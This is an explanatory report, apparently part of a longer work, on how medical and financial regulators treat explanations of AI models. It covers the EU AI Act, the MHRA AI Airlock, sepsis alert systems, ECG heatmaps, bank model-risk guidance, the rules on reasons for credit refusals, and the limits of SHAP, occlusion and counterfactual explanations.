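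Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. The article mentions interpretation tools as a possible aid. Like Article 13, it sets a goal for the reader's understanding. The studies of clinicians' decisions give little reason to assume that saliency explanations serve that goal.

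Under the EU's AI Act, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires that assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The same body is supposed to check compliance with both laws in one procedure. The Medical Device Regulation also requires clinical evidence of safety and performance, which a manufacturer can't replace with a persuasive explanation.

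Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but it seldom helps a patient whose doctor used a medical device. It covers decisions based on the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and emergency triage of patients. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone whom a triage system placed at the back of the queue could therefore invoke the article. It excludes devices that are high-risk only because of medical device law, so a patient generally could not invoke it over a cardiologist's use of an ECG classifier.

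Where Article 86 applies, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, but it does not have to list SHAP scores. A hospital might answer that the software had rated the patient as non-urgent and that a nurse had agreed after finding normal blood pressure and no chest pain. That would tell the patient how the hospital reached its decision, but not how the model reached its rating.

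The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

| Systems | New date for the high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under existing safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

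The amendment postponed the duties on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it will presumably have little practical effect before December 2027. Articles 13 and 14 did not yet apply to medical devices at the end of 2026.

### What the British regulator heard

The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs the AI Airlock, a programme that tests how well current rules suit AI products. In March 2025 it held a workshop on explainability with clinicians, developers, academics and regulators. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports the participants' views and states that it is not formal policy. The case study was OncoFlow, which uses language models and rules to extract facts from cancer patients' records and match them with treatments, so the workshop did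 not examine heatmaps over a signal.

Participants wanted explanations suited to the reader, since regulators need to know how a model behaves across all its predictions, while clinicians mainly want to know about the patient in front of them. Because too much detail could overwhelm clinicians and too little could encourage blind trust, the group favoured a summary with more detail on request. It recommended that the MHRA consider criteria for each group of users, and some participants suggested a standard template for written explainability statements.

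The report notes that explanation methods often add a layer of interpretation without showing how the model works, which can increase the risk of human error. Clinicians may start to doubt their own judgement when they override the software. One participant asked what people should do when two AI systems disagree, since both could be wrong. The group wanted software to state what it had left out, and developers to test explanations carefully with the people who would use them.

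MHRA also draws on BS/AAMI 34971, a standard for managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices. The standard defines explainability as presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand, and asks for the weight of each feature where possible. If a model is too opaque for this, the manufacturer should justify the opacity and reduce the risk by other means. A feature weight shows only how important an input is, but the workshop report adds that a model using blood pressure and cholesterol should reveal how it uses them as well as how important they are.

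SHAP divides whatever output a model gives among its inputs, so even a model that had learned to recognise the hum of an ECG machine would get an orderly bar chart. The report is therefore too optimistic in suggesting that SHAP scores can give regulators confidence that a model's decisions rest on real data rather than guesses. A regulator would need performance results from other hospitals and tests for suspected shortcuts.

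The recommendations appear in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). A second phase, with seven AI technologies, ended in March 2026, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

### Two sepsis alerts, with and without reasons

Some hospitals have used opaque models without explaining individual predictions. Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model, in its emergency department in 2018. Rapid-response nurses monitored the risk scores and, when worried about a patient, phoned the emergency doctors. Sendak, Elish and colleagues described the project in *The Human Body Is a Black Box* (2020). The team relied on testing the model with Duke's own patients, involving the staff who would use it and leaving the decision to the doctors. It also wrote a one-page sheet of "model facts", similar to the source attributes that ONC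 later required.

Duke asked for proof of performance and for understandable information about the tool as a whole. The phone call gave the doctor some of what people expect from an explanation, because the nurse had looked at the patient's record and could discuss it. However, the call took staff time that a list on a screen does not.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, shows clinicians the factors behind each sepsis alert and asks them to confirm or dismiss it. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied it in five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before treatment, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients.

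This is encouraging for the alert, but the comparison is between quick responses and slow or absent ones, so it doesn't test whether including reasons with an alert makes a difference. Clinicians may also respond faster to patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise. Neither hospital system's experience shows whether adding a list at Duke, or removing the one at Johns Hopkins, would have changed how patients were treated.

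### An ECG product with importance shading

Commercial software already adds heatmaps to ECGs. Powerful Medical's *ECGxplain™* (2025) describes a feature of PMcardio, which checks standard ECGs for signs of a heart attack. The feature shades the background behind the trace a darker blue where the signal had more influence on the model's prediction. It also scores each lead's influence by removing that lead and measuring the effect on the prediction. The company says the feature helps clinicians understand why the software flagged a case, and also recommends it for teaching.

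The lead scores are a form of occlusion, so they come from an experiment on the model. Reading "V3 had a large influence" therefore gives a cardiologist better grounds for believing that the output depended on V3 than seeing an unexplained patch of colour would. But the description omits what replaces a removed lead, and the result may depend on the replacement.

Neighbouring chest leads often show the same ST elevation, so removing one lead at a time can also miss repeated evidence, as with the ten abnormal heartbeats. Powerful Medical tells readers that a lead without a score had minimal or no effect. That is true when only that lead is removed, but a clinician could easily conclude that the model had ignored an obviously abnormal trace, similar to the puzzling leads that clinicians noticed in Riek and colleagues' study.

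The shading is harder to assess because the company doesn't name the method behind it or report a faithfulness test. It does say that the model works on 2.5-second segments, long enough for two or more heartbeats. A buyer could ask for removal results on ECGs from its own patients, separated by diagnosis, because the same method performed differently on ischaemia and bundle branch block.

The company says the heatmap is available for every positive case. A clinician can therefore use it to question a false alarm, but may see no shading when the software misses a heart attack.

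## What have financial regulators and banks asked of explanations?

Bank supervisors want banks to understand their models well enough to control them, and consumer law requires lenders to give applicants reasons for a refusal. These two demands call for different explanations, because a validator, who checks a model on the bank's behalf, can run it thousands of times, while a refused applicant only gets a letter.

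Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) examined what supervisors already require and how far complex models can meet those requirements in *Managing explanations*. They wrote for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The views are their own, not official positions of the BIS or of the committees that set global banking standards.

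### How the rules on models imply explainability

Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is faulty or staff misuse it. To manage it, a bank rates each of its models for risk, has independent staff validate them and monitors them in use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six sets of guidelines from five countries. Only a couple mention explainability explicitly, but all contain duties that are hard to carry out on a model nobody understands.

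| Duty | What supervisors expect | The difficulty with a complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A record of the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limits | The logic is spread over thousands or billions of weights |
| Validation | Independent staff judge whether the design is sound | There may be no theory to judge it against |
| Challenge | Managers and users question the model | They can't trace an odd output to an assumption |
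| Monitoring | Staff check whether new conditions have undermined the assumptions | Nobody has stated all the assumptions |

Suppose a fraud model starts giving high scores to small payments at petrol stations. If the model were a simple scorecard, the fraud team could find the item that adds the points and ask the developers to justify it, but a recurrent network has no such item. The bank could produce a list of SHAP values for each payment, but these lists would not show how the network treats petrol stations in general. To learn that, validators would have to vary the amount, the merchant and the timing and plot the resulting scores. This takes longer than reading a list, but validators have the access to do it.

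Under the guidelines, banks should also apply the duties most strictly to their riskiest models. Complexity raises a model's risk rating, so the models hardest to explain are held to the strictest standards of explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this somewhat ironic, but it seems right to examine an opaque model more closely if a bank uses it to decide who gets a mortgage.

One existing rule comes close to requiring plausibility. It applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against possible losses. Dutch regulators, whom Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, point out that these models' results must be "plausible and intuitive", although an AI model's counterintuitive estimate may be more accurate. A validator who applied the rule strictly could reject a good model because its results were surprising, and approve another model that relied on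 a sensible-looking shortcut.

### Less explanation in return for safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues name five weaknesses of explanation tools. An explanation may not match the model's actual decision, and it may not hold for a wider population. A small change in the input can alter the explanation drastically. A misleading explanation can look plausible, and there is no accepted metric for whether an explanation is correct or complete.

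They suggest that a bank may need several explanation methods, because one may not be informative enough. Several methods can serve different readers, but one method's results can't confirm another's. If SHAP and LIME list different features for a refused loan, the bank still has to test the model to find out which list is more accurate. If the lists agree, both may still be wrong because the methods used the same unsuitable reference input.

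Supervisors also need to understand the methods, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues rightly say that this will take training. In a footnote, they mistakenly describe LIME as giving higher weights to risk factors whose alteration leaves the output most similar to the original. By that description, a factor that made no difference to the output would rank highest. LIME's closeness weights apply to the altered copies of a case, not to its risk factors.

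Their main proposal is that supervisors could let banks use a model that falls short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and supervisors would take account of how risky the use is. In return, the bank would need safeguards such as:

- frequent tests of whether outputs stay consistent, some of them by outside parties;
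- continuous monitoring, better control of data and more human oversight;
- circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions;
- for high-impact uses, readiness to withdraw the model quickly when a flaw appears.

Supervisors could limit the use of complex models in capital calculations to certain kinds of loan, or set a higher floor on the capital requirements calculated with them.

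The case for the proposal is that a ban on opaque models could leave banks with worse predictions, which also harm customers. The floor is a particularly good safeguard because it limits the damage even if nobody understands the model. The other safeguards are weaker against spurious signals, because a model that relies on a shortcut can give consistent outputs for as long as the shortcut works.

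The performance condition could even favour such models. A fraud model that relied on the "card replaced" field, which staff fill in only after confirming a fraud, would appear to perform far better than simpler models and so to deserve a waiver. A bank that applied for one should therefore have to measure performance on records as they stood at the time of each prediction. Supervisors would also need to measure the shortfall in explainability, which is difficult because there is no accepted metric.

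### Insurance

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards for insurance supervision, published a paper on AI in July 2025. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it as calling on supervisors to require insurers to explain outcomes meaningfully, especially where they affect consumers or an insurer's solvency. Insurers could use only simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional calculations. They could also deploy a complex model provided they use tools such as Shapley values or LIME alongside it and recognise the tools' limitations.

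The IAIS says insurers could consider a simpler model if the risks are high or explanation tools are too limited. If a complex model can't reach the desired level of explainability, they should consider guardrails and human oversight, and document them. A model that can't be relied on in unfamiliar conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

One of the IAIS's examples shows how much a short explanation can leave out. An insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Suppose the average customer pays $600 and this one pays $640:

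| Factor | Change from the average premium | Share of all changes, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|
| Driving history | +$80 | 40% |
| Vehicle type | −$60 | 30% |
| Location | +$40 | 20% |
| Everything else | −$20 | 10% |

The percentages are correct, but the customer would probably conclude that the car had made the insurance more expensive. Stating the starting premium and the changes in dollars would take no more space.

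### National rules at the end of 2026

American regulators have replaced the guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the new text on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) retains "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with enough independence and influence to get a model changed. It mentions "interpretability measures" only as an example, along with comparison to other models, of how to check a model's design when its theory is hard to evaluate.

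The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can, however, act on legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (AI that can take actions by itself).

The change removed guidance that was more explicit about explanations. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the handbook that its examiners had used since 2021, along with guidance on credit-scoring models and on models that detect money laundering. Under the handbook, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, banks were expected to decide whether a model was explainable enough for its use when its design was hard to evaluate. Examiners were also to assess whether risk ratings took explainability into account.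 A bank can still do both, but the new guidance does not mention either explicitly.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for examiners on generative and agentic AI on 4 November. Federal agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean what they previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) includes credit decisions and fraud detection among the uses the framework covers, and tells examiners that stronger controls may be appropriate where a failure would have worse consequences. The framework creates no new requirements, as Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, but examiners may look more closely at real-time credit decisions and at systems that release payments held on suspicion of fraud.

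Explainability is one of the factors in the framework's illustrative risk ratings. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the rating depends on whether staff can trace an output to a rationale good enough to meet legal duties, such as giving reasons for a credit refusal. This requirement is demanding if examiners take "trace" literally, because showing a real link between the rationale and the output would take the kind of edit-and-rerun test described earlier for ECG rationales.

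If a US bank used a system like OCBC's money-mule detector, the April guidance would cover the model that scores customers, because that model is not generative. The November framework would cover the language model that turns the SHAP scores into prose. Two teams could each approve their own part without either checking whether the prose matched the scores.

Canadian guidance gives explainability more space. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. OSFI reports that institutions asked for more guidance on explainability during consultation, and that it added some for each stage of a model's life. In the 2023 draft, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, OSFI already expected validators to ensure that the people concerned could understand the model.

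In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued its principles in May 2023. Under these principles, a model that is hard to explain counts as more complex, which affects its risk rating. The regulator also expects banks to understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to its users.

The Swiss regulator, FINMA, comes closest to asking how a model behaves. Its 2024 guidance states that nobody can critically assess results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. Where firms had to justify decisions to clients, employees, investors, auditors or FINMA itself, FINMA examined explainability more deeply, including what drove the model's results or how the model behaved under different conditions. Checking behaviour under different conditions would have distinguished the models $2x$ and $x^2+1$ in the ST-segment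 example.

Singapore's new guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including the generative systems that the US guidance from April leaves out. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed them in November 2025 (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management*, 2025) and adopted them on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the requirements on oversight and risk-management systems apply from October 2027, and those on capabilities and life-cycle controls from October 2028.

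| Country | Text | Date | Bearing on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint guidance on model risk | April 2026 | Interpretability measures are one optional check |
| United States | Examiners' framework for generative and agentic AI | November 2026 | Explainability affects a use's risk rating |
| Canada | Guideline E-23 | Applies from May 2027 | Guidance for each stage of a model's life |
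| United Kingdom | Model risk principles | May 2023 | Poor explainability adds to a model's complexity |
| Switzerland | AI guidance | 2024 | Deeper checks where firms must justify decisions |
| Singapore | AI risk guidelines | Apply from October 2027 and October 2028 | Life-cycle controls for all forms of AI |

### Reasons owed to customers

Explanations for validators should mainly describe how a model behaves across many cases. But a refused applicant wants to know about one decision, and can check the facts behind it better than anyone at the bank. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that most guidance on model risk does not cover what a bank owes the people its models affect. Those duties come largely from consumer and data protection law.

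In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses a credit application to give the applicant an adverse-action notice. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the actual reasons. If a scoring system caused the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. The lender must include a principal reason even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness.

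This rule requires more of an explanation than any of the health rules discussed earlier. The stated reason must have affected the decision, whether or not it sounds plausible, but the rule doesn't prescribe a test for this. Banks that use AI are not exempt. Legal 500 quotes the OCC's November 2026 statement that super intelligence "does not change the bank's underlying legal obligations", and the OCC lists adverse-action notices among the duties that explainability must serve.

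The EU Court of Justice took a similar position in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile-phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. The court ruled that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

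The court held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. It might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs her rights against the company's.

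The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be true of the model as well as clear. The court's suggested answer can also be tested, by running the model again with a higher income to see whether the result changes. A list of SHAP scores does not establish whether a higher income would have changed the result.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for credit but largely not for fraud detection. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) identifies credit and insurance underwriting as the specifically financial uses that the Act classes as high-risk. The insurance category is limited to life and health cover. The credit category covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, and expressly excludes those that detect financial fraud. The duties start in December 2027, and a refused borrower may then also be able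 to invoke the Act's right to an explanation.

Fewer explicit requirements therefore apply to a fraud analyst's ranked list than to an underwriter's, even though a blocked account can harm a customer more immediately than a refused credit card. Data protection law may still help the customer if the block was automatic and its effects were serious.

### From scores to a refusal letter

Suppose a lender awards points for four items in an applicant's credit history and approves anyone with at least 185. An applicant gets 135, and the lender wants to give her two reasons for the denial. The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose them. The lender can pick the items on which her score was furthest below the average of applicants whose totals were at or slightly above 185, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

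| Item | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Gap to those who just passed | Gap to all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 40 | 45 | 75 | 5 | 35 |
| Share of credit limit used | 30 | 55 | 60 | 25 | 30 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 40 | 42 | 20 | 22 |
| Recent credit applications | 45 | 50 | 58 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 135 | 190 | 235 | 55 | 100 |

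The letter lists her use of credit and the age of her oldest account under the first method, and missed payments and her use of credit under the second. Both versions are accurate, but the lender has chosen a reference input, as in the heart rate and lactate example. The letter would be clearer if the lender stated the comparison in it.

Suppose she receives the first letter, pays down her card and waits until her oldest account has aged. Her scores on both items rise to the average for applicants who narrowly passed. This brings her total up 45 points to 180, and the lender refuses her again. The letter correctly listed the two items on which she was furthest below those applicants, but she had read it as a list of what she needed to fix.

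This scorecard is an easy case because its points add up. Suppose the lender switches to a neural network that has learned to score moderate borrowing highest. Other things being equal, it awards 60 points to someone who uses 30% of their credit limit and takes off one point for each percentage point above or below that. An applicant who uses 5% gets 35 points. SHAP gives this input a large negative score, which the software turns into the standard phrase "share of credit limit used". The letter identifies the right input but not whether it is too high or too low, so he assumes that he borrows too much, pays off his remaining balance and drops to 30 points.

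The name of an input can also mislead. A model that reads a year of bank transactions might respond to the absence of salary payments. If the lender has labelled that feature "income", its letter will give "insufficient income" as the reason to an applicant who earns a good salary but has it paid into another bank. She would dispute that reason and might not discover what had gone wrong. "We found no salary payments in this account" would accurately describe what the model responded to, and she could correct the problem with a payslip.

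If a language model writes the letter, it can also cite a feature that counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal, and the lender would then be giving a false reason. This was the most common kind of direction error that Van den Bulck and his co-authors found. The automatic checks described earlier could catch it before the letter goes out.

Counterfactuals avoid several of these problems. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of telling someone that the bank would have approved the mortgage if their average debt had been 15% lower. This gives a direction and an amount, and the bank can confirm it by running the model. But usually more than one such statement is true. The first applicant, who needed 50 more points, could have gained 25 from fewer missed payments and 25 from lower use of credit, or 35 from fewer missed payments and 15 from fewer recent applications. The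 lender chooses which route to mention, and the statement may stop being true when the lender updates the model. A counterfactual also might not name the principal reasons, so an American lender could not simply send one instead of the required statement.

### What banks do

Banks mostly use the explanation methods whose limits earlier sections described. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that found feature importance and SHAP were the most common methods among British financial firms. Banks surveyed by the European Banking Authority also reported using counterfactuals. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate the capital it needs against credit losses, so explanations matter for capital as well as for customers.

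Models bought from outside are harder for banks to understand. Half of the respondents in the British survey said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Supervisors disagree about how well a bank must understand such models. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. Japan's regulator accepts that validation may have to rely on the best information available. The American guidance of 2011 suggested that banks might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. The 2026 version drops that suggestion from its advice on validating vendor models but still calls for banks to understand a vendor model's design, data and performance.

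Few banks could honestly claim to understand a large language model fully, so the Emirati rule would be hard to meet, though it sounds the safest. The old American suggestion may produce better evidence than an explanation from the vendor. A bank that can only vary the inputs and watch the outputs learns directly how the model treats missed payments, provided that the altered records are realistic. The bank could write the right to run these tests into the purchase contract.

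FinRegLab, an American non-profit research centre, and researchers at Stanford independently tested explanation tools for lending from seven companies, alongside open-source methods, and published the results in 2022. Some tools reliably identified features that affected the models' predictions about refused applicants, even for complex models, but no tool was best on every test. These results are more encouraging than the impossibility theorems might suggest, because the researchers tested particular credit models, not every model that could exist. They don't show that a lender's own tool works on its own model. They also may not apply to models that use raw transactions, because the tested models used summaries of people's credit files.

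Supervisors may soon be able to run such tests themselves. The BIS's innovation arm started Project Noor with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA to build prototype tools for supervisors to examine the AI models that financial firms use. At present, a supervisor often sees the explanations a bank has chosen to include in its validation report. With access to the model, the supervisor could change an applicant's income or missed payments, rerun the model and check whether the result supports the reasons in the refusal letter.
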